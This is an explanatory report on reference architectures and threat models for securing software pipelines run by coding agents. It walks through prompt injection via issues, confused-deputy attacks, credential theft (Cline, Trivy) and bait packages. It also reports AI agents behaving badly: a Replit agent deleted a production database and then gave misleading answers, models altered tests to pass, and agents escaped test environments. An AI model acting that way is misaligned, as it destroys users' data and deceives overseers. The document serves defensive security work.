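# Reference architectures for securing software pipelines run by coding agents

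## How a software pipeline run by coding agents works

Software teams automated the routine parts of their work long ago. When a programmer changes some code, a server compiles it, runs the tests and, if they pass, ships the result. Language models now do much of the surrounding work. They sort bug reports, write fixes, review changes, edit build settings and start releases, and often a person looks only at the finished change. Securing such a pipeline means deciding what each model may read, which permissions it holds, where it runs, who approves its changes and what can stop it. Companies and researchers have begun to publish general designs for this, called reference architectures.

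### Agent, harness, pipeline and factory

A coding agent is a language model that reads code, runs tools and commands, and proposes or makes changes on its own. Some agents work beside a programmer who corrects them as they go, while others run unattended. Stripe's *Minions*, a post on the payments company's engineering blog, describes unattended agents that write all the code for more than 1,300 merged changes a week, with people reviewing the changes.

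The model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, turns that text into action. It gives the model a list of tools, receives a request such as "run the test suite", checks whether the request is allowed and, if so, runs the command and returns the output. The model then picks its next step. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, calls this cycle a loop: gather context, act, check the result, and repeat until some condition holds. Harnesses can reach outside tools and data through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for such connections.

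A CI/CD pipeline (continuous integration and continuous delivery or deployment) is a series of automated steps that build, test and deploy software whenever code changes. On GitHub, the largest host of source code, workflow files in the repository define these steps. According to *GitInject* (2026), an event such as a new pull request starts the steps on a runner, the machine or container that executes them. A pull request is a proposed change that waits for checks and review before anyone merges it into the main code. Because the workflow files are in the same repository as the code, a pull request can also propose changes to the pipeline that will check later pull requests.

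A software factory is the whole system of agents, people, tools and rules that turns a request into released software. Osmani traces the term to a 1968 paper by Bob Bemer. A software factory does not have to involve agents, and MITRE's *Software Factory* uses the term for a shared set of tools that automatically builds and tests an application every day. Writers on agents disagree about what counts as a software factory. Jiang and Lysenko (2026) require only specialised roles, common tools and a repeatable process in *Instant Software Factories*. Shrivu's definition in *Designing Software for Software Factories* is stricter. It includes the surrounding organisation, requires the factory to take raw bug reports from customers, and allows people to step in only to review at certain stages or to stop the work.

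Harness, pipeline and factory differ in what they cover. A harness surrounds one agent at work, so its limits apply only to that agent. A pipeline acts on changes, whether a person or an agent wrote them. The factory includes both, along with the queue of requests, the people, and the rules on who may alter a harness or a workflow file. Usage varies somewhat. Osmani, for example, counts the sandbox (an environment that limits the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach) and the approval gates as part of the harness. For security, it is better to keep them separate from the harness, because a check that runs in the same program as the agent may fail along with it.

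An agent can also be a step inside a pipeline. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) uses "agentic workflow" for a workflow that calls an agent. The agent runs in the workflow's environment and may inherit its files, its token permissions and its credentials for outside services.

### How much of the work agents already do

In the broadest count, GitHub's yearly report *Octoverse* (2026) found that 17% of pull requests began with an agent's draft in March 2026 and more than 40% did in September. The September share was 110 million pull requests, about six times the March number, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026). These figures count first drafts, so they may include pull requests where a person steered the agent throughout, rewrote the draft or threw it away.

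The share of pull requests that come from agents varies a good deal between companies. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) attributes more than 70% of Uber's pull requests to agents, including agents that run locally. A growing share of Uber's agent sessions start without a human, to review code, repair failed pipeline runs or sort alerts. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that agents raise coding output but create a bottleneck in code review. According to a UA.News summary of the study, *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, agents accounted for 10.8% of merge requests (another name for pull requests) and 23.3% of review comments. The average wait from submission to merge grew by 49% after firms adopted agents. The study's data ends in March 2026, before most of the growth that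 GitHub recorded.

Jiang and Lysenko, who work at the security company Socket, studied who edits the pipeline itself, which the figures above don't show. In the software factory they examined, about 30 agents run on fixed schedules to maintain a tool that patches other software. Over 15 days, the agents created most of the factory's workload, filing 95% of 704 new issues, and wrote 40 of the 58 pull requests that changed the CI workflows that check their work. People reviewed those changes, and the human maintainer made all 16 changes to the agents' instructions. Because the study covers one organisation over two weeks, it can't show how common this division of work is.

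### A bug in a date library

For example, many programs might depend on an open-source library that does arithmetic with dates. A user notices that adding one month to 31 January gives 3 March instead of 28 February, and files an issue, which is a public report on the project's page. A triage agent labels the issue as a bug and asks for a version number. Another agent writes a fix and a new test and opens a pull request. The pipeline runs every test against the proposed code while a review agent comments on it. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, approves the fix and merges it. A release job then builds version 4.2.1 and uploads it to a public package registry. Other projects install it from there, some of them automatically.

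In a project that has taken no special precautions, access at each stage might look like this:

| Stage | Actor | Reads | Can change | Secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Any user with an account | Public code and documentation | The text of the issue | None |
| Triage | Triage agent | Issue text, comments, older issues | Labels, comments, assignments | Token for the issue tracker; key for the model service |
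| Fix | Fixing agent | The issue, source code, instruction files, web pages, packages it installs | Files in its working copy; a new branch and pull request | Repository token; model key; credentials for connected tools |
| Checks | Runner with test scripts; review agent | The proposed code, which the tests also execute | Pass or fail results, review comments, stored build files | Whatever the runner holds, such as passwords for test services |
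| Merge | Maintainer, or a merge agent under the maintainer's rules | The change, test results, review comments | The main code | Token with write access to the main code |
| Release | Release job that a person or an agent starts | Main code, version number, change notes | The package that everyone installs | Registry publishing key; signing key |

Actors lower in the table have more authority. The user in the first row can write a few paragraphs of text, while the release job can put code on the machine of everyone who updates. But the fixing agent reads the user's text, and so does any person or model that later opens the issue to understand the fix.

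The last column depends heavily on how the pipeline is set up. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), a post about the design of its Agentic Workflows product, explains that everything in an ordinary workflow on GitHub Actions, the company's pipeline service, shares one trust domain. Tokens sit in environment variables and configuration files, where every process on the machine can see them, even if it doesn't need them. A project can instead split the work into jobs with separate permissions. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the documentation for Agentic Workflows, describes a design in which the agent's job has read-only access and a later job, with only the write permission it needs, posts the comment or opens the pull request.

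### Fixed steps, and steps that choose

Pipeline security was developed for scripts. A workflow file for the date library might list four commands: fetch the code, install the dependencies, run the tests and upload the results. Anyone who reads the file knows what the runner is meant to do, in which order and with which secrets, so defenders could concentrate on who may edit the file and which outside components it pulls in. Fixed steps never made a pipeline safe, since the tests execute code that a stranger may have written. But because the intended behaviour was known in advance, it was reasonable for the steps to share a trust domain. GitHub describes this sharing as a feature for deterministic automation because it gives steps broad access, lets teams combine them easily and performs well.

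When a pipeline uses an agent, the pipeline file contains an instruction such as "find the cause of this bug and fix it". The model chooses its commands at run time based on what it has read so far, which may include the issue, the code, an error message and a page of documentation. Two runs on the same issue can therefore use different commands. A reviewer can tell from the permissions and network access in the file which actions are possible, but can predict little about which ones the agent will take. A clean trial run also proves less than it would for a script, because a different issue may lead the agent to run commands that the trial did not test.

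Teams use coding agents for changes that are too complex for scripts. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* describes a maintenance system that has merged more than 2.5 million automated pull requests over several years, the vast majority without human involvement. Its scripts worked well for simple edits but could not handle harder ones, such as replacing calls to a programming interface, so Spotify added a coding agent. Unlike a script, which an engineer can inspect before letting its changes merge unreviewed, an agent makes choices that nobody can inspect in advance.

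A middle course is to put the work on a graph, as Osmani describes it. For a bug, the engineer sets the steps in advance (reproduce it, find the cause, try a fix, run the tests, send it to review) and the conditions for moving between them. The agent can work freely within each step, but it cannot skip the tests or declare the fix approved.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. This is possible because a language model receives its task and that material as one sequence of text, and nothing in the sequence reliably marks where instructions end and data begins. Suppose the report about 31 January also contains a paragraph asking the triage agent to include the project's configuration in its reply. If the agent complies and the configuration contains a token, the reply makes the token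 public. Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would prevent this leak even if the agent mistook a stranger's text for the maintainers' instructions. GitHub cites this kind of leak, through issues, comments and pull requests, as a reason to keep secrets away from agents altogether.

One response is to write more instructions. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of such workflow files, quotes one from a repository for Microsoft's Azure cloud service that tells the agent to treat issue text as untrusted and never follow instructions in it. The rule probably helps, but the model receives it as text, just as it receives the issue, and has to apply it correctly every time.

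The confused deputy is an older problem in which a program with authority acts under the direction of someone without it. Norm Hardy, who named it in 1988, described a compiler with permission to write in a system directory that also held billing records. A user who wasn't allowed to change those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name. The compiler correctly followed the request and used its own permission to overwrite the file.

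Coding agents fit this description. The user who reported the date bug cannot push code to the library, but the fixing agent can, and it acts on the user's words. The user could steer it through prompt injection, or could openly ask for a fix that relies on a particular outside package, and the agent might accept the request as reasonable. A filter for disguised instructions would pass that issue because it contains none. The project needs a separate check on whether this user is allowed to cause this change.

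### What threat models and reference architectures offer

A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, who or what could harm it, what they can do, and which dangers it leaves out. For Agentic Workflows, GitHub assumes that an agent, whether buggy or steered by an attacker, will try to read and write things it should not, communicate over unintended channels, and misuse the channels it does have. GitHub leaves out attacks on the underlying hardware and cryptography, as well as side channels, which leak information through such things as timing. A threat model should make clear what each control is for, and readers can check it for threats that no control addresses. A list of threats gives little information about how likely each one is, and it cannot include attacks that nobody thought of, so it is useful to test the list against recorded incidents.

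A reference architecture is a general design that a team adapts to its own system. It sets out the parts, the permitted connections between them, and the enforcement points outside the agent, where a fixed policy allows, refuses or holds an action. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body, published one for software factories in 2022, before agents were common in them. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a design with three layers. The bottom layer uses a virtual machine and containers to isolate the agent. The middle layer handles configuration, controlling which parts start and which tokens each receives. The top layer splits the work into stages and limits what may pass from one to the next.

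For the date library, a reference architecture should tell the maintainers which component holds the publishing key, what must be true before that component uses it, and which protections survive if an attacker takes over the fixing agent. On the last point, GitHub says that the separation at the bottom layer of its own design should hold even if the agent's container runs hostile code, but that a flaw in the firewall, the container software or the hardware could undo the guarantees of the layers above. Evidence from tests and incidents is needed to show whether a project has built the design correctly and whether the design stops real attacks.

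## Threat models and the incidents that test them

Harm to the date library could come from three sources. A stranger could write an issue that steers the triage agent, or publish a harmful package that the fixing agent installs. An attacker could steal the key to the package registry, or take over a tool the pipeline already runs, such as a code scanner. The fixing agent could also do damage without an attacker, for example by deleting a test it cannot make pass.

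Each source of harm needs its own defences. A filter for hostile text does not stop an agent from making its own mistakes, and a stolen key remains dangerous however much the agent improves. One kind of harm can also lead to another. An outsider who files an issue may be able to use it to reach the registry key, and would then no longer need the agent. A threat model for a pipeline therefore has to cover the release job and the people who install the package, as well as the agent.

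### GitHub's assumptions about its own agents

GitHub's threat model for Agentic Workflows, introduced above, treats a buggy agent and a hijacked one alike. This is practical because the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

The threat model also includes harms an agent can cause without access to any secret. An agent could open more pointless issues and pull requests than the maintainers can handle, or fill the repository's comments with objectionable links. In the date library, even the triage agent could do this, although its token allows little more than commenting and labeling.

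GitHub's threat model covers the triage, fixing and review agents until their proposed writes take effect, and GitHub's main defence is to hold and check those writes first. The post does not discuss a maintainer who approves a plausible but harmful fix, or an attacker who reaches the release job through another workflow. It also treats the firewall, the gateway to outside tools and the proxy for model calls as trusted, so it is much more useful for dealing with a compromised agent than a compromised tool.

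### OWASP's ten risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). More than 100 experts and practitioners helped write it. The list is about agents that plan, choose tools and act across several systems. It covers agents of every kind, including office assistants and payment systems, so it does not define pipeline stages. The table below explains each risk, following *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), and gives a possible case in the date library.

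| Risk | What goes wrong | Possible case in the date library |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Text that the agent reads replaces its goal | An issue turns the triage agent to a different task |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Told to tidy up old issues, the triage agent closes valid ones |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority meant for someone else | The triage agent inherits the fixing agent's repository token |
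| Agentic supply chain | A tool, prompt or outside agent loaded at run time is malicious | The fixing agent connects to a tampered documentation server |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | The fixing agent runs a script that a web page recommends |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information persists and affects later tasks | A stored note says that the month-end tests are unreliable, so the agent ignores them |
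| Insecure communication between agents | Someone forges, alters or replays a message | A merge agent receives a false approval in the review agent's name |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | A mistaken "urgent" label leads to a rushed fix, merge and release |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds sure | The maintainer reads a confident summary and skips the code |
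| Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and keeps acting | The fixing agent edits files that have nothing to do with the issue and leaves them out of its summary |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) says that its ten risks are not theoretical, and it cites a named incident or exploit for six of them. For the other four, which are identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and misplaced human trust, it gives plausible scenarios that don't show the problems have happened. In one scenario, a security agent mistakes normal traffic for an attack and sets off a chain of automatic shutdowns.

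The incident cited as an example of rogue agents caused harm without an attacker. According to Sotiropoulos, an agent on the coding platform Replit invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about what it had done. A filter on incoming text could not have helped, because nobody had sent the agent anything hostile. If the agent's credentials had not allowed it to delete production data, the mistake would have stayed small.

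A list of risks doesn't show how the parts of a system connect. The maintainers of the date library could read all ten entries and still not know which job should hold the publishing key, or which other jobs can affect that one. The list does give some attention to stopping agents. *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP, says the recommended measures include "kill switches" that can quickly revoke compromised tools or agent connections across many deployments.

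### MAESTRO and a pipeline with three agents

MAESTRO is a method for building a threat model of a particular system. The analyst divides the system into seven layers: the language model, the data it draws on, the agent software, the infrastructure, the monitoring, the security and compliance rules, and the surrounding people and outside services. The analyst then looks for threats that start in one layer and cause damage in another.

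MAESTRO's *Worked Example* applies the method to a hypothetical company. One agent reviews pull requests, another sets up cloud infrastructure, and a third tests, builds and deploys the software. The agents pass messages through a shared queue, and a person must approve every deployment to production. The example covers five sources of trouble: an outside attacker, a malicious insider, a compromised dependency, a compromised agent, and wrong model output that nobody intended. These include all three starting points for harm.

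The example describes eight threats and rates each for severity and likelihood. Prompt injection through a pull request is the only one rated both critical and likely. Leaked secrets in the agents' output and approval fatigue, in which overloaded reviewers approve deployments without really examining them, are also rated likely but less severe. Poisoned container images and forged messages between agents are rated critical but only possible. These ratings are judgements about an invented system, not measured frequencies.

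The attack chains are more useful than the ratings. In one, a harmful pull request misleads the review agent into approving it. The other two agents act on that approval, and the person at the end also approves after seeing a record of approved code and a healthy trial deployment. The deployment agent is a confused deputy because it cannot tell a sound approval from a manipulated one.

One proposed control is to sign every message between agents. Signatures would expose a forged approval, but they would not help in this chain, because the approval comes from the review agent itself and its signature would be valid. Another proposed control is to compare the review agent's verdict with the results of a conventional code scanner. This is more likely to work, because persuasive text in the pull request would not change the scanner's results.

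Another chain of events starts without an attacker. The infrastructure agent adds an unnecessary network rule that opens a port, the rule survives later deployments, and an outsider finds the port weeks later. Monitoring reports success throughout because the change was part of an approved plan.

The date library example covers the checks, the merge and the release. It has no triage agent and no agent that writes code, so an outsider can't attack the pipeline by filing an issue, and the pull request is the earliest point of attack. None of the example's 32 proposed controls halts an agent. The closest are an automatic rollback after a bad deployment and the isolation of affected containers. The example marks 20 of the 32 as not implemented, including every control against approval fatigue.

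In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) built a scanner that sorts its findings into MAESTRO's layers and ran it on the working code of a typical assistant with five tools, including a command shell and a database. The scanner found nine threats among 169 data flows. The worst combination was a path from the user's text through the model to the shell with no permission check. They report the same gap in the vast majority of the dozens of codebases they have scanned, but they give no counts and are writing about their own product.

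The scanner mainly covers the model, data and agent software layers because these are visible in source code. Leath and Huang say the other four layers will need evidence from running systems. Those layers include the secrets manager and the permissions of the release job, so a project could pass the scan and still keep its publishing key in the wrong place.

### Threats that grow with autonomy

"Vibe coding" means describing software in plain language and leaving most of the programming to a model. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies and sorts the dangers into 21 threats. It assumes five kinds of adversary: an outsider, an insider who misuses legitimate access, a compromised agent, someone who controls a connected service, and someone who tampers with the model or the packages it uses. The paper also counts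 an agent as "compromised" if its own decisions are unreliable, even when no one has attacked it.

The survey's main addition is a scale of autonomy from level 0, where a tool completes lines of code, to level 5, where an agent starts tasks by itself. At level 3 the agent runs commands while a person supervises the session. At level 4 it plans, writes, tests and submits a whole change, and the person judges only the result. For each threat, Jha and colleagues rate the worst consequence at each level:

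| Threat | Level 2: edits files | Level 3: runs commands | Level 4: works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Reaches the repository | Runs on a developer's machine or build server | Reaches production |
| Model installs an invented package name that an attacker has registered | Reaches the repository | Runs on a developer's machine or build server | Reaches production |
| Model writes insecure code unprompted | Reaches the repository | Reaches the repository | Reaches production |

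At levels 4 and 5, all 21 threats can reach production. The fixing agent in the date library works at level 4, but a maintainer still reviews its pull request before merging it. Whether a flaw gets through depends on the quality of that review, which the ratings do not measure. The ratings are worst cases based on the judgement of Jha and colleagues.

The survey covers more of the date library than the other threat models do, from the text of the issue to the deployed software, and it treats the pipeline itself as a target. Text in an issue or build log could lead an agent to add a harmful step to a workflow file while making a repair. A review agent could fail to recognise a harmful change and approve it. A developer in a hurry could also tell the agent to make a failing pipeline pass, and the agent might do so by disabling the tests. Jha and colleagues cite research in which leading AI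 models often altered tests they could not pass legitimately.

They also describe compound threats, in which every step is permitted and only the combination does harm. In one case, an agent with access to GitHub read a public issue, then a private repository, and then put the private contents into a public pull request. A control that examined one action at a time would have allowed all three, because the agent had permission for each. The missing control was a rule on moving data from private places to public ones.

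In their survey, Jha and colleagues are pessimistic about defences. They find that most depend on a model's own judgement, and that most were designed and tested for assistants that only make suggestions. They propose limits on what agents may do and how far agents may delegate work, but do not examine how to stop an agent or a pipeline stage once something has gone wrong.

### Cline: from the issue tracker to the release key

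Cline is an open-source coding agent, and users can install its command-line tool from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish an unauthorised release of the tool. Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) states that the release was available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026), citing the security company StepSecurity, reports roughly 4,000 downloads.

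The damage was small because the false version only installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent program that the users had not asked for, and was otherwise identical to the previous release. The same token would have let the attacker publish malicious code.

The weakness behind the theft dates from December 2025, when Cline added an agent to triage incoming issues. Any GitHub user could send the agent text by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. Rizwan compares this to giving every GitHub user a shell. The agent could read the repository and write to issues but could not change code. However, its job shared a cache (files kept for later runs) with the nightly release job, which held the publishing credentials. Anyone who controlled the triage job could therefore influence the release job.

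The boundary between triage and release failed. The npm token was at risk whether or not the triage job held it. GitHub's model correctly treats an agent that reads strangers' issues as untrusted and recommends that agents hold no secrets, but keeping secrets from the agent would not have been enough at Cline. The project also needed to stop the release job from loading files that the triage job could affect. MAESTRO's example has no triage agent, but its general point applies because the release job trusted material from an earlier stage without checking it.

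Cline also had time to prevent the release. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January, but Cline did nothing about it until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the triage agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Rizwan does not describe the theft, although he credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly release jobs.

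Several controls would have limited the damage: a triage agent without a shell, a release job without a shared cache, and publishing credentials that expire after each run. Cline has since adopted the last two. It dropped the triage agent and says any replacement will be read-only and have no shell.

### Trivy: a scanner that collected secrets

Trivy is an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that many projects run automatically in their pipelines. On 19 March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of it. They also tampered with the ready-made pipeline step that runs Trivy on GitHub, redirecting 76 of its 77 version tags to malicious code, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The altered step collected whatever secrets it could find on the runner, then ran the usual scan, so the results looked normal.

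The attackers had first gained access in late February through a misconfigured workflow that exposed a privileged token. Aqua Security replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, so the attackers kept their access. The Trivy team contained the March attack within about three hours, but the attackers returned on 22 March and published more malicious versions.

The best-documented victim is the European Commission. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers used the compromised Trivy to steal a cloud key from the Commission on 19 March. The Commission's security team received its first alerts five days later. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names and email addresses, from a service that hosts websites for up to 71 clients within the EU institutions. Another group later published the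 data.

Two boundaries failed. A version tag can be reassigned, so pipelines that referenced the Trivy step by tag received different code under the same name. Pinning the step to an exact commit, which nobody can alter, would have protected those pipelines. The scanner also had access to credentials it did not need. CERT-EU found that the Commission received the bad version through normal update channels, and the stolen key gave control over other cloud accounts. A key with narrower permissions would have limited the loss however the malicious code arrived.

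Aqua Security's commercial products offer a rough comparison. The company builds them outside GitHub, with separate pipelines, secrets and signing systems, and reports no sign that the attack reached them.

The threat models cover a compromised scanner less well. GitHub's model concerns agents, whereas a scanner is a fixed step of the kind that projects have long trusted. MAESTRO's example includes poisoned container images and compromised dependencies, but it lists a vulnerability scanner only as a defence, and none of its eight threats is a compromise of that scanner. Jha and colleagues come closest by including an adversary who controls an outside tool, but they mean a tool that the agent uses. In the date library, a scanner would run in the checks stage, where it could read everything the runner holds.

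An AI agent may have taken part on the attackers' side. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) describes an account that attacked seven repositories between 21 and 28 February and ran its own code in five of them, including Trivy's. The account called itself an autonomous security research agent built on a Claude model. The date and target fit Aqua Security's description of the first break-in, but that does not prove the bot took the token used in March. Aqua Security considers it plausible that a known criminal group, TeamPCP, was responsible for the attack.

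The bot did not need a new kind of weakness either. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory issued during the campaign, describes a search of public repositories for insecure workflows that a human attacker could also exploit. An agent can search many more repositories in a week, so attackers are likely to find a careless setting sooner.

### A false extension and trojaned packages

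Attackers have also exploited the popularity of coding agents to deceive developers. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 2 November that someone had published a fake extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. The extension gathered information about the developer's computer and tried to open a hidden remote connection. The boundary between the marketplace and the developer's machine failed because a familiar product name was accepted in place of proof of who had published the extension. A list of approved publishers would have kept the extension out, and a sandbox with restricted network access could have blocked the connection.

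The trojaned packages for Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, also belong to the category OWASP calls the agentic supply chain. In the date library example, such packages and extensions reach the fixing agent's machine, or the maintainer's, before the pipeline runs any checks.

### Harm with no attacker

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments, Reuters reported in December. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that an agent under test attacked a real software project.

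These events support GitHub's decision to assume that an agent will behave badly, whatever the cause. They are harder to place in the other threat models. OWASP has an entry for rogue agents, and Jha and colleagues include unreliable agents among their adversaries. MAESTRO's example includes wrong model output, which it rates as a low to moderate capability, and its main illustration is an agent that opens a network port by mistake. An agent that pursues a harmful course over many steps needs stronger limits than one that makes a single error, because it may try another route when the first fails.

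### Which incidents needed an agent

The Cline attack began with a triage agent that let text from strangers run as commands on a runner. Without the agent, the attacker could not have reached the release job from the issue tracker. The publication was ordinary credential theft. It took place eight days after Cline had removed the agent, with a token that should no longer have worked.

For the victims, the Trivy incident was purely credential theft. An agent may have found the first weakness, but the pipelines that lost their secrets were running a conventional scanner. A project that uses no agents, such as a date library, could have lost its publishing key in the same way.

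The fake Claude Code extension was conventional malware that used an agent's name, and none of its reported behaviour required a model. Only the incidents without an attacker, such as the database deletion at Replit, depended on an agent at every stage.

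## Controlling what agents read and install

The report about 31 January is text from a stranger. Before a model reads it, the date library's maintainers can decide whether the issue starts an agent, what form the agent receives the text in, and which other issues and comments the agent may fetch. GitHub's Agentic Workflows has a control for each of these decisions. The fixing agent also brings in packages, plugins and connected tools, which need separate checks because they run as code.

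### Who may start a run

A trigger rule sets which events can start an agent and which people can trigger it. Under the defaults in GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, an issue, push or pull request starts a run only if it comes from someone with write, maintainer or administrator rights in the repository. GitHub cancels any other run with a warning, so a stranger's bug report would not start the agent.

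A triage agent is not much use if it ignores strangers. The maintainers could let anyone start it, as Cline did, but GitHub rates that setting as high risk in a public repository. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports research showing that a single untrusted issue could compromise workflows that use those companies' agents. The maintainers could instead run triage every night. GitHub skips the role check for scheduled runs, which outsiders cannot start, but the agent may still read what outsiders have written.

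Pull requests from forks carry more risk. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, whose owner can change anything in it and propose those changes to the original project. The changes may include test scripts or the instruction files that steer an agent. If an agent processes them while holding the project's credentials, the fork's owner can trick it into misusing its access, which is known as a confused deputy problem. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that a malicious pull request could lead such an agent to leak secrets or alter the build.

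For this reason GitHub blocks agent runs on pull requests from forks unless the maintainers name the forks they accept. The check compares the repositories' ID numbers, so renaming a fork does not get around it. GitHub applies a similar check to workflows that start when another workflow finishes. Without it, a run from a fork could set off a second run inside the project.

Once a run starts, GitHub can give the agent a cleaned copy of the issue. Cleaning removes control characters and links to untrusted domains, disables mentions that would notify other users, and limits the length. It does not remove harmful instructions written in plain English.

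### Trust levels for issues, comments and code

Agents seldom read only the issue they were given. The fixing agent may also search older reports and read comments and related pull requests, any of which a stranger could have written. With integrity filtering, a gateway between the agent and GitHub intercepts each response, assigns every item a trust level, and removes items below the workflow's minimum before the response reaches the model.

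GitHub bases the level on the author's role, on whether a maintainer has merged the item, and on whether the repository is private. In the date library, which is public, the levels would work like this:

| Minimum level | What the agent can read | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Main code and merged pull requests, whoever wrote them | Reviewing or restructuring code |
| Approved | The above, plus issues and comments by owners, members and collaborators, and pull requests from the project's own branches | Updating documentation, fixing bugs |
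| Unapproved | The above, plus items by past and first-time contributors | Triage |
| None | The above, plus items by accounts with no link to the project | Spam detection |

Maintainers can override the result for particular accounts or items. Content from a blocked account always stays hidden. A refusal label lowers an item to "none", while an approval label, or an author on the list of trusted users, raises it to "approved". If an item has both labels, the refusal label takes precedence. Projects can also let maintainers raise or lower an item with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the thumbs-down takes precedence if an item has both.

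Public repositories use "approved" by default, so the agent would never receive the stranger's report. GitHub's example maintenance workflow lowers the minimum to "unapproved", which lets in contributors, including first-time ones, but would still hide a report from someone with no link to the project. The maintainers could set the triage agent to "none" and, as GitHub advises, review its output before applying it. The fixing agent could stay at "approved" and receive the report only after a maintainer had read and labelled it.

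This arrangement brings back some of the work that the triage agent was meant to save. The fixing agent doesn't see a newcomer's report until someone labels it, even if the report is correct. Reports from regular contributors go through even when they are vague. The gateway logs each item it removes, with the author and the reason, so maintainers can at least see how much it filters out.

The levels are only as reliable as the decisions behind them. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can post "approved" comments, and a harmful change becomes "merged" once a careless reviewer accepts it. Untrusted text could also pass between agents as approved. If the project lists the triage agent's account as a trusted bot, the agent's comments count as approved even when they repeat a stranger's words. OWASP recommends treating one agent's output as untrusted input to the next.

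The filter also covers only material from GitHub, so a web page that the fixing agent opens has no trust level. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the underlying model, decentralised information flow control, which labels data by secrecy as well as trustworthiness. GitHub records the secrecy labels but does not yet enforce them, so the filter can't stop an agent from copying private content into a public pull request.

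### Why rewording defeats a content filter

A content filter checks text for suspicious phrases or scores its quality. An attacker can rephrase a request, spread it over the title, body and comments, or hide it in a sensible bug report. Each new version takes almost no effort to write and is another chance to get through. GitHub Next calls this a game of cat and mouse. Maintainers can make the filter stricter, but then it starts to reject honest reports.

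Rewording an issue does not change who posted it. To pass an integrity filter, the attacker needs an account with standing in the project or an endorsement from someone who has it. Getting either takes far more effort than rewording an issue, but attackers have managed it. The 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, followed a long campaign to win its maintainer's trust (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*).

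GitHub bases its case for integrity filtering on this reasoning, not on measured attack rates. Content filters are still useful for text that a project has to let in, such as everything a triage agent reads at the "none" level.

### Invented names and bait packages

If the fixing agent decides that month-end arithmetic needs a helper package, it may name one that does not exist. Anyone can register an unclaimed name on npm or on PyPI, the main Python registry, so an attacker who guesses the name can put code on the machine of anyone who installs the package.

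In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) measured how often models invent package names. He collected 199,840 responses to programming requests from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names against the live registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. The study he repeated, by Spracklen and colleagues (2025), is now out of date. It found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, all from 2023 and 2024.

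All five models invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Within about six months, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one with malware. Researchers or defenders may have made some of these registrations. However, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

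Churilov did not test agents that can look up packages, and these agents may make fewer such mistakes. A lookup only helps until an attacker registers the name, because the package then exists and the agent's check succeeds. OWASP therefore suggests also checking the package's age, download count and maintainer history.

Attackers can also write real packages that suit an agent's task. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs named PromptMink and links to a North Korean group. The attackers published bait packages that offered cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code, but depended on other packages that stole secrets. When npm removed one of the malicious packages, the attackers replaced it and kept the bait, along with its reputation. ReversingLabs counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven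 months.

In February 2026, a commit co-authored by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, added the malware to a cryptocurrency trading program. Pezo thinks coding agents may have been the real targets, because each package came with boastful documentation about how well it worked. This inference rests on the documentation and two known cases of adoption, so it is weak evidence that agents are easier to fool than people.

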